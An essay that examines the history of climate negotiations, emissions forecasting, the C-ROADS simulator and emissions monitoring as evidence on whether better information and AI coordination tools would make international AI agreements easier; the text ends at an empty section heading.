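# Climate policy as evidence on whether better information and models bring agreement

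## The climate talks and the question they are used to answer

Some argue that an international agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) can wait. Governments cannot yet forecast well what AI systems will do or easily check what a rival is building. Proponents of waiting expect better AI to fix this through AI coordination tools, which are AI systems that help parties forecast, find deals, bargain, check compliance or bind themselves. Agreement would then be easier to reach than it is now, even if AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had become a large part of the economy by then.

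Climate policy offers a partial test of whether better information and models bring agreement. Climate science, emissions monitoring and economic modelling have improved greatly since the 1980s, and governments have met almost every year since 1995 with access to the results. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to agreeing to burn less coal, oil and gas, they should be close to a deal by now.

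Perlo (2025) wrote *After Paris* just after an international AI summit in that city. Drawing on the climate record, the paper warns that governments should start on binding AI agreements at once because delay will make later action harder. The argument is only about delay and does not involve AI tools. Perlo grants that the comparison is loose. A few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing, whereas every large economy burns fossil fuels. Having fewer parties might make an AI deal easier to reach, but Perlo adds that the rivalry over AI raises greater security fears than the climate talks did.

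The simplest measure of how badly the talks have gone is the carbon dioxide (CO2) that the world emits each year from fossil fuels and industry. EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, lists 22.7 billion tonnes for 1990 in its *2025 report* (2025) and 40.0 billion tonnes for 2025 in its *Country Fact Sheet*. EDGAR's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) gives the rise as 76.3%. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) has the same 1990 figure in a separate series, so the starting point is not in much doubt. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% for 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran has cut oil use. None of these figures show what emissions would have been without the talks.

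### From Rio to Antalya

Scientists had the most influence near the start. *Phase I* (Kuzemko 2026), a history of how climate became a matter for policy, describes a 1988 conference in Toronto that called for a 20% cut in worldwide CO2 emissions by 2005. Kuzemko cites the political scientist Steven Bernstein, who regards that year as the high point for independent science. Afterwards, governments began to see how much action would hurt them politically, and scientists had less influence. Fossil emissions rose by about 35% between 1988 and 2005 in Friedlingstein's series.

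The first treaty was the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. It came into force in 1994 and had 198 members by the end of 2022. The convention required its members to report their emissions. Developed countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, but no member accepted a binding limit.

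According to Maslin, Lang and Harvey (2023), in *A short history of the successes and failures*, members of the convention accept "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that countries which have emitted more should do more. The United States produced over 20% of all CO2 emitted between 1850 and 2021, and India produced 3.4%. The paper also attributes the use of consensus at the COP, the members' yearly conference, to their failure to agree on rules of procedure, since consensus applies when there are no rules. Any country can therefore block any decision. Decision-making itself was still among the items on which the 2026 conference failed to reach consensus, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

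The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for developed countries, which undertook to bring their combined emissions 5.2% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Kuzemko counts 41 states with targets. Developing countries had none, on the assumption that they would take them on after 2012. Vice-President Al Gore signed for the United States in 1998, but under President George W. Bush the country, which at the time produced about a quarter of the world's CO2, declined to ratify and so was not bound by its target. The protocol came into force in 2005, after Russia ratified it, and in 2012 the parties added a second commitment period of eight years.

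Kyoto never limited the emissions of China, India or the United States. Those three countries produced 53% of the world's emissions in 2024, according to EDGAR. China accounts for 63% of the net increase in global emissions since 1990.

The 2009 Copenhagen conference was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that bound all the major emitters. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% unconditionally, and by 30% if other developed countries accepted binding targets. The talks broke down, and developing countries accused the Danish hosts of surprising them with a ready-made text. In the last two days, President Barack Obama wrote a short accord with Brazil, South Africa, India and China. It recognised the scientific case for keeping warming below 2°C and let each country set its own voluntary target. The full conference only "noted" the accord, so it was not binding, although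 the members adopted most of its content a year later. Maslin and colleagues point out that this was also the first time developed and developing countries had both accepted commitments to act on emissions.

In Prospect's *Where did climate diplomacy go wrong?* (2021), David King, formerly Britain's lead negotiator, said the talks failed because Obama could not accept binding limits without the approval of Congress, which had never voted for climate action, and because China had said beforehand that it would not sign unless the United States did. King and other negotiators spent the following years looking for a form of agreement that Obama could join without asking Congress. They found a process in which every country volunteers its own contribution.

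The Paris Agreement, which 196 countries adopted in 2015, set a common goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member must submit a pledge, report on its progress and submit a new pledge every five years. These procedural duties are binding, but each country chooses the size of its pledge and is not obliged to achieve it.

The conferences since then have mostly argued about how to carry out the Paris Agreement. In Dubai in 2023, at the end of the first collective review of progress, the members called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". This was the first decision to name fossil fuels as a whole, after almost three decades of conferences, but the call puts no legal duty on any particular country. In Belém, Brazil, in 2025, many governments wanted a roadmap for this transition,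 but the main text did not mention fossil fuels, and the Brazilian hosts took up the roadmap outside the formal negotiations.

The 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, adopted several items that Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes as fairly limited or procedural, but the main political text, the "Antalya pact", collapsed. Alongside the negotiations, around 80 countries voluntarily signed up to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035.

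The United States is out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. Its first absence lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. President Donald Trump announced another withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The country still belongs to the 1992 convention but is due to leave it in 2027.

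### Why a country might refuse a deal it understands

King's account of Copenhagen describes each side watching what the other would do, and mentions no dispute about the science. Economists call the underlying problem free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself.

In a hypothetical world of ten identical countries, a country that cuts its emissions spends $5 billion and prevents $10 billion of damage. That damage would have fallen evenly on all ten, so each country, including the one that paid, avoids $1 billion of damage.

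- If all ten cut, each pays $5 billion, is spared $10 billion, and comes out $5 billion ahead.
- If nine cut and one does not, the one that held back pays nothing, is spared $9 billion, and comes out $9 billion ahead.
- If only one cuts, it pays $5 billion, is spared $1 billion, and comes out $4 billion behind.
- If nobody cuts, nobody gains anything.

Each of the ten countries is $4 billion better off not cutting emissions, whatever the other nine do. If all ten reason this way, none of them cuts, and each misses the $5 billion it would have gained if all had cut.

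Every country in the example knows all the figures. A better forecast would change a country's choice only if it changed the figures a great deal. One country's cut would have to prevent more than $50 billion of damage for that country's tenth to exceed the $5 billion it paid. Real countries differ from these in size and exposure, and they meet again every year, which gives them some chance to reward and punish one another. The EU tried to use that chance at Copenhagen by making the last 10 percentage points of its offered cut depend on what others did.

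Worry about free-riders has done political damage. Perlo recounts that Kyoto's exemption for China caused a backlash in the United States, where politicians saw that they would be capping their own economy while a competitor burned as much coal as it liked. As late as 2023, the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

Free-riding is a problem even when everyone would gain from a deal. Another problem is vested interests, which are firms, workforces, regions or states whose income or assets would lose value under an agreement. Suppose one of the ten countries sells coal and would lose $20 billion of income if all ten cut. It would gain $5 billion like the rest but end up $15 billion worse off, so it will oppose the deal even if it trusts the other nine completely. The others would gain $45 billion between them and could pay it to agree, but they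 might not.

Vested interests can also grow while the talks go on. An activity becomes entrenched when so much income, infrastructure and political power depends on it that it is hard to restrict. China emitted 3.6 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2000, soon after the Kyoto negotiators had put off the question of its targets. By 2015, when it joined in adopting the Paris Agreement, it emitted 10.7 billion tonnes, and a limit would have threatened many more power stations, steelworks and jobs. This should worry anyone who proposes to wait for better AI tools, since AI agents could spread through the economy during the wait.

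### Four meanings of "agreement"

The prediction that AI tools will bring agreement can mean several things. Governments can agree on the facts, on a goal, or on binding duties, and they can then carry out what they agreed. A tool that helps with one of these may not help with the next.

Governments in the climate talks mostly agree on the facts. Perlo dates a very strong scientific consensus on the human cause of warming to 2001, and governments wrote the scientific case for a temperature limit into the Copenhagen accord. But they still fight over the science. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that divisions over climate science, as well as over fossil fuels, derailed the talks in Antalya.

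Governments have also agreed on a common goal, the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement. A limit for the whole world does not set how much any one country must cut its emissions, which is largely why so many governments could accept it.

The talks have made the least progress on binding duties. Kyoto set binding limits on emissions, but only for developed countries that ratified it. Paris covers nearly every country, but its binding duties are procedural, such as submitting plans and reports. No treaty has yet set binding emissions limits for nearly every country, and none requires a country to produce or burn less fossil fuel.

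Compliance is harder to judge, because it depends on what a country promised. Perlo writes that many countries fell short of their Kyoto targets, but the protocol let a country cover an excess with credits bought abroad, so the number that fell short depends on whether those credits are included. Compliance is even harder to judge under Paris. King told Prospect that some nations were "cheating" and named Australia, but he went on to describe countries volunteering whatever they found easy. A government that pledges business as usual and then delivers it has kept its word. The agreement also has no penalty for dropping a pledge, as the United States did with the one it made in 2024. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports a United Nations estimate that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century even if the other countries met all their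 pledges.

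## Better forecasts of warming, and what negotiators did with them

To project the warming under a set of pledges, such as the UN's figure of 2.6°C, scientists have to know how strongly the climate responds to CO2. They usually express this as climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of CO2 in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. In 1979 about ten scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and estimated climate sensitivity to be "near 3°C with a probable error of 1.5°C". The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019) quotes this estimate.

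*Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, a 1979 report by the National Research Council, assessed only how well anyone could project the effect on the climate if CO2 rose on a known schedule. It did not predict how much fuel people would burn. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the work, noted in the foreword that the ocean would slow the visible warming, and warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

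### What improved

Research was slow to narrow Charney's range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, with no best estimate. Its 2021 report narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave a best estimate of 3°C, as Charney's group had. McSweeney's *IPCC* (2021), which compares the panel's reports, explains that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. The 2021 report also gives a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, which means a chance of at least 90%.

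A simple formula shows why the narrowing matters. If S is the climate sensitivity, C the amount of CO2 in the air and C₀ the pre-industrial amount, then

eventual warming from CO2 = S × log₂(C / C₀)

The air now holds roughly one and a half times as much carbon dioxide as it did in pre-industrial times. The table shows the formula's results for that level and for twice the pre-industrial level.

| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 1.5 times pre-industrial CO2 | Eventual warming at double |
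|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C (bottom of the 2013 range) | 0.9°C | 1.5°C |
| 2.5°C (bottom of the 2021 range) | 1.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 3°C (best estimate) | 1.8°C | 3°C |
| 4°C (top of the 2021 range) | 2.3°C | 4°C |
| 4.5°C (top of the 2013 range) | 2.6°C | 4.5°C |

Until 2021, a government that wanted to burn more coal could point to the bottom of the IPCC's range, where a doubling of CO2 would cause 1.5°C of warming, the stricter of the two Paris limits. At the bottom of the new range, a doubling exceeds both limits. Governments had already adopted the Paris Agreement six years earlier, under the wider range, and they have not accepted binding limits on emissions since the range narrowed. If doubt about the physics had been holding them back, the narrower range should have helped.

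The IPCC's statements about human responsibility also became firmer with each report. Government delegates approve the summaries line by line, so they had accepted each of these statements.

| IPCC report | Human role in warming | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Humans are "capable of" raising the average temperature | 1992 convention, with no binding limits |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol of 1997, with binding limits for developed countries |
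| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the recent warming | Kyoto came into force in 2005 without the United States |
| 2007 | "Very likely" | Copenhagen accord of 2009, with voluntary targets |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" that humans were the dominant cause | Paris Agreement of 2015, with pledges that each country sets for itself |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet | A call in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels; collapse of the main text in 2026 |

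Governments accepted their strictest obligations, the Kyoto limits, when the IPCC could say only that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on climate. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments were waiting for proof. The later certainty may still have helped, since Paris covers far more countries than Kyoto did, and without the science it might have been weaker or might not exist.

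The temperature forecasts have held up well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, a 2020 paper by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched, as did four more once the comparison allowed for the modellers' errors about future emissions. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection ran too warm, largely because he overestimated future emissions of methane and halocarbons (gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans). The models' physics was more accurate than the modellers' guesses about human behaviour, which Charney's group had wisely not tried to predict. Exxon's scientists made similarly accurate forecasts inside the company.

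More research did not reduce every uncertainty. In 2013 the IPCC judged it very unlikely, meaning a chance of at most 10%, that the system of Atlantic currents that warms Europe would collapse this century. By 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that the system would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and it no longer gave a probability. This is an example of threshold uncertainty, not knowing what level of emissions or warming would trigger a catastrophe. Laboratory games suggest that this kind of uncertainty makes cooperation much harder.

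### What 217 policymakers did with a forecast

A forecast can be right and still not persuade the people who have to act on it. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) tested this by interviewing 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, including eight heads of delegation, at the 2015 Paris conference. The paper describes more than half of them as active negotiators, but its table lists only 104 (48%).

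The interviewers first asked each person to suppose that every country would carry out its current pledge. The person then gave a probability for each of four outcomes in 2100: warming of less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, or more than 4°C. Next, the interviewers showed a path on which the world's emissions stayed roughly level after 2030, together with the warming that 30 climate models projected for that path. They asked for the four probabilities again, this time taking the path as given. Each person saw the models' results in one of three formats, which the researchers assigned at random:

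- a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the average
- the same box, plus a dot for each model that fell outside it
- the same box, plus a dot for every model.

Of the policymakers, 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly and another 61% moved towards it, while 18% did not change their answers. Most of those who moved did not go far. Seeing the output of 30 climate models reduced the average distance between the policymakers' answers and the forecast by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32 on the researchers' measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

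The third format, which showed a dot for every model, worked best. Policymakers who saw it were more likely to move closer to the forecast, perhaps because they could see how the models clustered. The advantage was not statistically significant on the researchers' other measures, so it only weakly supports the idea that better presentation would solve the problem.

In May 2016 the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with MBA students from seven European business schools, who had spent several months preparing to play countries in mock climate talks. (The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its methods and tables.) The students started with much the same beliefs as the policymakers but moved closer to the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly. The format did not affect their responses.

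Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations for the policymakers' caution.

The first is confidence in the initial answer, which the typical policymaker rated at 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the typical student at 4. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones ended up further from the forecast, but confidence made no difference among negotiators.

Negotiators may also have avoided, knowingly or not, giving numbers that clashed with their government's position. They ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers did. The researchers call this difference robust, but it is not statistically significant in some of their tests.

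The third explanation is that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The interviewers asked how warm the world would get if emissions followed a certain path. Someone who knew the talks well might have doubted that emissions would follow that path, and answered with the warming they expected instead. If so, the policymakers were not resisting the science. Bosetti and colleagues leave this explanation out of the journal version of their paper, but they do grant there that people who knew of controversies over the forecasts could reasonably have given more weight to their own views.

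A better forecast might persuade someone who is merely overconfident, but it would do little to persuade a negotiator who is defending a national position, because that position was not a prediction.

The policymakers' first answers may matter more than their revisions. Before seeing the models, the median policymaker put the chance of keeping warming below 2°C at 8%. The same conference adopted the goal of staying "well below 2°C". Estimates published before the conference had projected that the pledges would lead to between 2.7°C and 3.5°C of warming. Governments adopted the goal and the pledges knowing that the pledges were not enough to meet it.

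### A simulator at the Copenhagen talks

The 3.5°C estimate came from Climate Interactive, an organisation that helped develop a simulator called C-ROADS. The simulator is the closest thing in the climate talks to an AI coordination tool. Its developers wanted negotiators to see immediately how a proposal would affect the climate, and had good reason to think that negotiators could not yet do this.

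Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues (2013), in *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations*, describe how countries stated their offers in terms that nobody could easily compare, such as a cut from 1990 levels, a cut from 2005 levels, or a cut in emissions per dollar of output. In 2008 Christiana Figueres, then Costa Rica's lead negotiator and later head of the UN climate secretariat, complained of a "dangerous void of understanding" about the consequences of each side's position. At a meeting in Bonn in 2009, one negotiator asked of the proposals, "how can we make any sense of them?" The large climate models could have helped in principle, but they took far too long to run during a negotiation.

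C-ROADS first converts each offer into tonnes, which can show that a promised cut would still let emissions rise. If a country meets a promise to cut its emissions per dollar of output by 45% while its economy triples, its emissions will be 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 times what they were, a rise of 65%.

The simulator then adds up the world's emissions and works out how much CO2 the oceans and plants will absorb. The rest accumulates in the air, as water does in a bath when the tap runs faster than the drain. People with scientific training often get this wrong, according to Sterman and colleagues. They may expect CO2 levels to stop rising when emissions stop rising, but emissions have to fall until they match what nature removes. Finally, C-ROADS calculates the temperature, sea level and ocean acidity.

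C-ROADS runs in about a second on a laptop and loses little accuracy in the global averages. Its projections of warming by 2100 were within 0.1°C, on average, of those in the IPCC's 2007 report. It cannot show the effects on a particular country.

The US State Department's climate envoy used C-ROADS to analyse other countries' proposals. Tsinghua University in Beijing built a version that breaks China's emissions down by province, and the UN Environment Programme drew on C-ROADS in its assessments of the gap between pledges and goals. The simulator projected 4.5°C of warming by 2100 if countries kept the pledges they had confirmed by December 2011 and then held their emissions constant, compared with 5°C with no pledges. Adding unofficial and conditional offers lowered the projection to 3.5°C.

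Two of the developers, Drew Jones and Beth Sawin, attended the whole of the 2009 Copenhagen conference, where C-ROADS analysed proposals in real time. *Climate simulator plays role in COP15*, an article published the following month in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, reports that the simulator did better there than its makers had expected. Only the United States and China were using it officially.

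David King blamed the positions of those two countries for the lack of a binding deal. Both had access to the best available tool for predicting the consequences, and neither changed its position. Sawin, like King, pointed to American politics: Obama could promise only what the Senate might approve, and the Senate would approve only what it thought voters would accept.

*The Road from Copenhagen*, a conference paper by the simulator's developers, takes the opposite view. It lists the lack of transparent models that policymakers could use in real time among the causes of the failure. This may be partly right. Almost 200 countries took part, and the simulator had only two official users. A shared model would also have made it harder to make a weak offer look better by choosing a favorable base year. But the paper's abstract gives no example of a proposal that failed because somebody misjudged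 its effect on the climate, and it is hard to see how wider use would have changed the votes in the Senate.

C-ROADS also leaves out the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of the damage from warming. Sterman and colleagues explain that these figures are contentious and that the data on them are poor. Leaving them out was sensible for a tool that every side had to trust. In the example of the ten identical countries, though, each country decides by comparing a cost of $5 billion with a benefit to itself of $1 billion. The countries could use C-ROADS to estimate how much warming a cut would prevent, but not whether making the cut was worthwhile for any one of them. An accurate estimate of those costs and benefits would have shown each country that it was better off not cutting.

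### Why the role-plays reach a deal

The developers also built a game called World Climate around C-ROADS. Players split into six delegations (the United States, the EU, China, India, and two groups for all other countries), negotiate pledges, and see how much warming the simulator projects from them. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018.

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) report in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* that, in their experience, the first round of pledges in the role-play always misses the 2°C goal. The pledges often lead to about 3.3°C of warming, much like the real pledges at Paris. Players are often surprised by how little they have achieved. The facilitator then explains how CO2 accumulates, and the players negotiate again.

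This is probably the best evidence that a simulator can correct a misunderstanding. The players' surprise suggests that they meant to do more and misjudged how much was needed. Real governments have had the same feedback for more than a decade, and they can't have been surprised by it for long.

*Making Progress Under Pressure*, by Dannecker and Noiseux, describes a Harvard workshop in which the participants did reach a deal. They used En-ROADS, a related simulator in which users choose policies and the model calculates energy use, costs and emissions. After several weeks of preparation, they played climate activists, clean technology firms, conventional energy, industry and commerce, and land and agriculture, with a UN team as go-between. They had four hours to agree and settled on a path to 2°C at the last second.

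The organisers tried to make the exercise realistic. Each side had confidential instructions that set out its interests and what would happen to it without a deal, and some sides could disrupt the process. But the person playing conventional energy had no coal business to protect. The coal seller in the ten-country example would end up $15 billion worse off under a deal, whereas a student playing that country loses nothing by giving way and may even win approval for it. The participants at Harvard did not have to get the pact through a parliament, face laid-off miners at an election, or worry that the other players would cheat over the next 20 years. They had also chosen to take a course on leadership in climate negotiations.

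The organisers then announced an unexpected second round, in which the participants played countries and had two hours to decide whether to support the pact they had just made as industries and activists. This was closer to the real problem, but Dannecker and Noiseux do not report how many countries supported the pact.

### Whether better-informed voters would have changed the outcome

Sawin's remark about the Senate identifies voters as the obstacle. *WORLD CLIMATE* (Sterman, Franck and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point more generally. Even if negotiators had agreed on a binding treaty, it argues, many countries could not have ratified it or carried it out, because too few people supported cutting emissions. Perhaps, then, the information went to the wrong people, and a better-informed public would have pushed governments into a deal.

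The evidence that better information brings agreement is mixed at best. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. Those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were, if anything, slightly less worried about climate change than the rest, and they were also the most divided. Greater scientific knowledge went with more worry among people who favoured equality and community, and with less worry among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. The researchers concluded that people use their reasoning skills to defend the view their own group holds.

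Later work has made this look less hopeless. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that the same pattern could appear among people who honestly want the right answer but trust different sources. The remedy would then be a messenger they trust. In the World Climate surveys, Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much from the game as those who supported it. A later study by Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation* (2021), found that players who began with individualist and hierarchical values shifted towards communal and egalitarian ones.

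The 2018 study covered 2,042 people in 39 sessions, 42% of whom filled in usable surveys before and after the game. On average, they learned more about the climate, felt more urgency and became more willing to act. The increase in willingness to act was linked to a greater sense of urgency, but not to gains in knowledge. The surveys recorded people's intentions shortly after a game, so they do not show whether anyone voted differently.

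A much larger test found that messages alone do little. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* in 2024, after trying 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective one for belief in climate change raised it by 2.3 percentage points. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points, the largest gain of any intervention. Messages that provoked negative emotions made people 12.1 points more willing to share climate information online. Participants could also have real trees planted by working through a tedious task. None of the interventions persuaded people to do more of it, and several led them to do less.

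## Better monitoring of emissions, and what happens to those who are caught

A government can believe the forecasts and still hold back because it doubts that other governments will keep their promises. Better monitoring should reduce that doubt. Verification, or checking whether a party has done what it promised, has become much more accurate since the 1990s, but it does not make anyone comply.

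### What monitoring can detect

Countries calculate most of their emissions, rather than measuring them, by multiplying the amount of each activity by an average emission rate. Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of CO2, so a country that burns 100 million tonnes of it reports 240 million tonnes of CO2. The method works well for fossil fuels because sales and taxes leave records. It works badly for methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas, because leaks leave no such records. In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC put the uncertainty in the world total at about ±8% for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, ±30% for methane and ±70% for CO2 from land use.

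Kyoto's combined cut of 5.2% was smaller than that 8%, but an official who uses the same emission rate every year repeats the same error, so most of it cancels out in a comparison between years. Errors in the fuel records are a bigger problem. In 2015 China raised its figure for the coal it burned in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes.

Teams of experts from other countries review developed countries' inventories under the UN convention. They check the methods, look for missing sources and compare the totals with international energy statistics, but they take no measurements of their own. Developing countries had much lighter duties until the first reports under the Paris Agreement were due at the end of 2024. By 2022 China had submitted inventories for only five years, the latest being 2014.

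Satellites can check emissions without relying on a government's own records. NASA has two Orbiting Carbon Observatories, one in its own orbit since 2014 and one on the space station since 2019, which measure how much sunlight the CO2 below them absorbs. A large power station often adds only about one part per million to a level already above 400, so its plume is hard to detect. In 2017, Ray Nassar and colleagues estimated the emissions of several American coal plants this way, and their figures came within 1% to 17% of what the plants had reported for the same days. But the free-flying satellite observes a strip only about 10 kilometres wide and rarely passes close to any given plant, so it can spot-check power stations but not verify a country's total emissions.

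Large methane leaks are easier to find because the air contains so little methane. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, describe a study in *Nature* in which satellites detected leaks with 92% to 100% accuracy on clear days. Measuring a leak's size is harder. In a test published in 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues released known amounts of methane as satellites passed overhead. The teams that analysed the images never reported methane when there was none, but only 55% of their estimates came within 50% of the true rate. Satellite data can still expose large errors in official figures, and the Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) reports that some countries appear to miscount their methane.

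Independent groups now publish their own emissions estimates without needing government permission. The best known is Climate TRACE, a coalition that Al Gore helped to found, which uses machine learning to estimate emissions from hundreds of millions of sources, based on satellite images and other data. Its accuracy varies a great deal. Kevin Gurney and colleagues found that its estimates of road traffic emissions in 260 American cities were about 70% lower on average than their own. Such estimates are more useful for detecting an unreported steelworks than for determining whether a country missed its target by 3%.

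### The deterrence condition

A party that weighs only costs and benefits will comply when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose it would gain $10 million by cheating.

| Chance of detection | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | $4 million | Cheats |
| 50% | $40 million | $20 million | Complies |
| 100% | $8 million | $8 million | Cheats |
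| 100% | None | None | Cheats |

With a penalty of $40 million, monitoring deters cheating once the chance of detection passes 25%. With a penalty of $8 million, or none at all, no amount of monitoring is enough. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem for arms control in a 1961 essay called *After Detection—What?* Detection deters a government from breaking a treaty only if the government fears what the others will do once they know.

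The penalty can be a fine, lost trade, embarrassment, defeat at an election or the collapse of a deal that the cheater valued. Cheating can also bring no gain, or even a loss, in which case information alone may be enough.

### Five thousand methane alerts

The Methane Alert and Response System, run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), comes close to testing the bottom row of the table. It uses satellites and AI to find large plumes, then notifies the government or company responsible. UNEP cannot punish anyone who ignores an alert.

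Most recipients ignore UNEP's methane alerts. The share of alerts that drew a response rose from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings*. By then, UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries. By June 2026 it had sent more than 5,000, as Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reports. The response rate had risen only to 13%, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

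A response to an alert also does not mean that the leak has been stopped. UNEP had confirmed cuts at 46 major sources in 13 countries by November 2026, up from 25 documented cases a year earlier. One leak can set off several alerts, so these figures do not give a repair rate. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) gives UNEP's estimate that the 46 cases did as much for the climate as taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. It also equates 125,000 tonnes of methane with nearly 2.5 million cars, which implies about 1.3 million tonnes for the 46 cases, compared with the roughly 120 million tonnes that fossil fuel operations release each year.

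Even so, a system with no penalty had some effect, and the deterrence condition suggests why. An operator can sell the gas it stops leaking, and may not have known about the leak. Such an operator gains little or nothing from "cheating", so an alert is useful to it. Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their alerts. Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly* names Yemen, Argentina and Oman among those at or near 100%. Countries that don't respond are not always indifferent, since New Energy World cites UNEP's view that technical barriers explain the low rates in some countries. UNEP now wants to help governments reach an 80% response rate by 2030, which could work well for countries that lack staff or equipment.

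In the United States, the non-profit Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies with very large leaks, and about half of them replied. Its chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman and colleagues that states differ in the incentives they offer for fixing leaks and the punishments they impose for failing to, and that many lack staff. California is the only state that uses satellites to enforce a methane rule.

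Promises to cut emissions have worked no better than alerts. More than 150 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary 2021 promise to help cut global methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. NewClimate Institute (2026) found that most of the largest emitters had not reduced their methane emissions since 2020, and found no evidence that signatories had done better than non-signatories.

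### Canada leaves Kyoto

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%, and lost the right to sell emission permits in the meantime. A country with a defective emissions inventory could also lose access to the permit market.

The penalty for poor emissions accounting seems to have worked. In April 2008 the protocol's enforcement branch ruled that Greece's system for estimating its emissions broke the rules, and suspended the country from emissions trading. Greece fixed the system, which cost little compared with being shut out of the market, and regained its trading rights in November.

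Canada's case involved much more money. The country had promised to bring its emissions 6% below the 1990 level on average over 2008–2012, but in 2010 they were about 17% above it. Canada's own government published the figures, so nobody had to catch it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that staying in would require spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits from abroad. The protocol let any member leave with a year's notice, and Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before its target period ended.

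Canada's actual bill might have been far smaller, since the price of Kyoto credits collapsed during 2012. But the treaty had no penalty for leaving, so even a small bill was a reason to leave. No other member imposed sanctions on Canada.

The rules would have been weak even if Canada had stayed. The 30% penalty applied to a future target, which the offending country would help negotiate and could refuse altogether. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period without leaving the protocol. Binding penalties also required a formal amendment to the protocol, and its members never adopted one.

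### What the Paris rules can require

The Paris Agreement dropped penalties and extended reporting duties to almost every country. Each member must submit an emissions inventory and an account of progress towards its pledge every two years, although the poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose. Developing countries that lack capacity can use simpler methods. Experts review the reports, and other governments can then question the country in public.

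The agreement requires this process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers can point out that a country has left out a source or miscalculated a total. The rules forbid them to judge whether its pledge or domestic policies are adequate. A separate committee can open a case when a country fails to submit a pledge or a required report, but it can only offer help, recommend a plan or publish a finding that the country did not report. It cannot act against a country for missing its own target.

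The treaty's rules were deliberately lenient because stricter ones would have kept some countries out, and Canada had just shown that a member could leave when a target became expensive. People can also use the reports to challenge their own government. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020, a kind of penalty that the treaty doesn't contain. This route depends on independent courts and a government that obeys them.

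### Cutting back the monitoring

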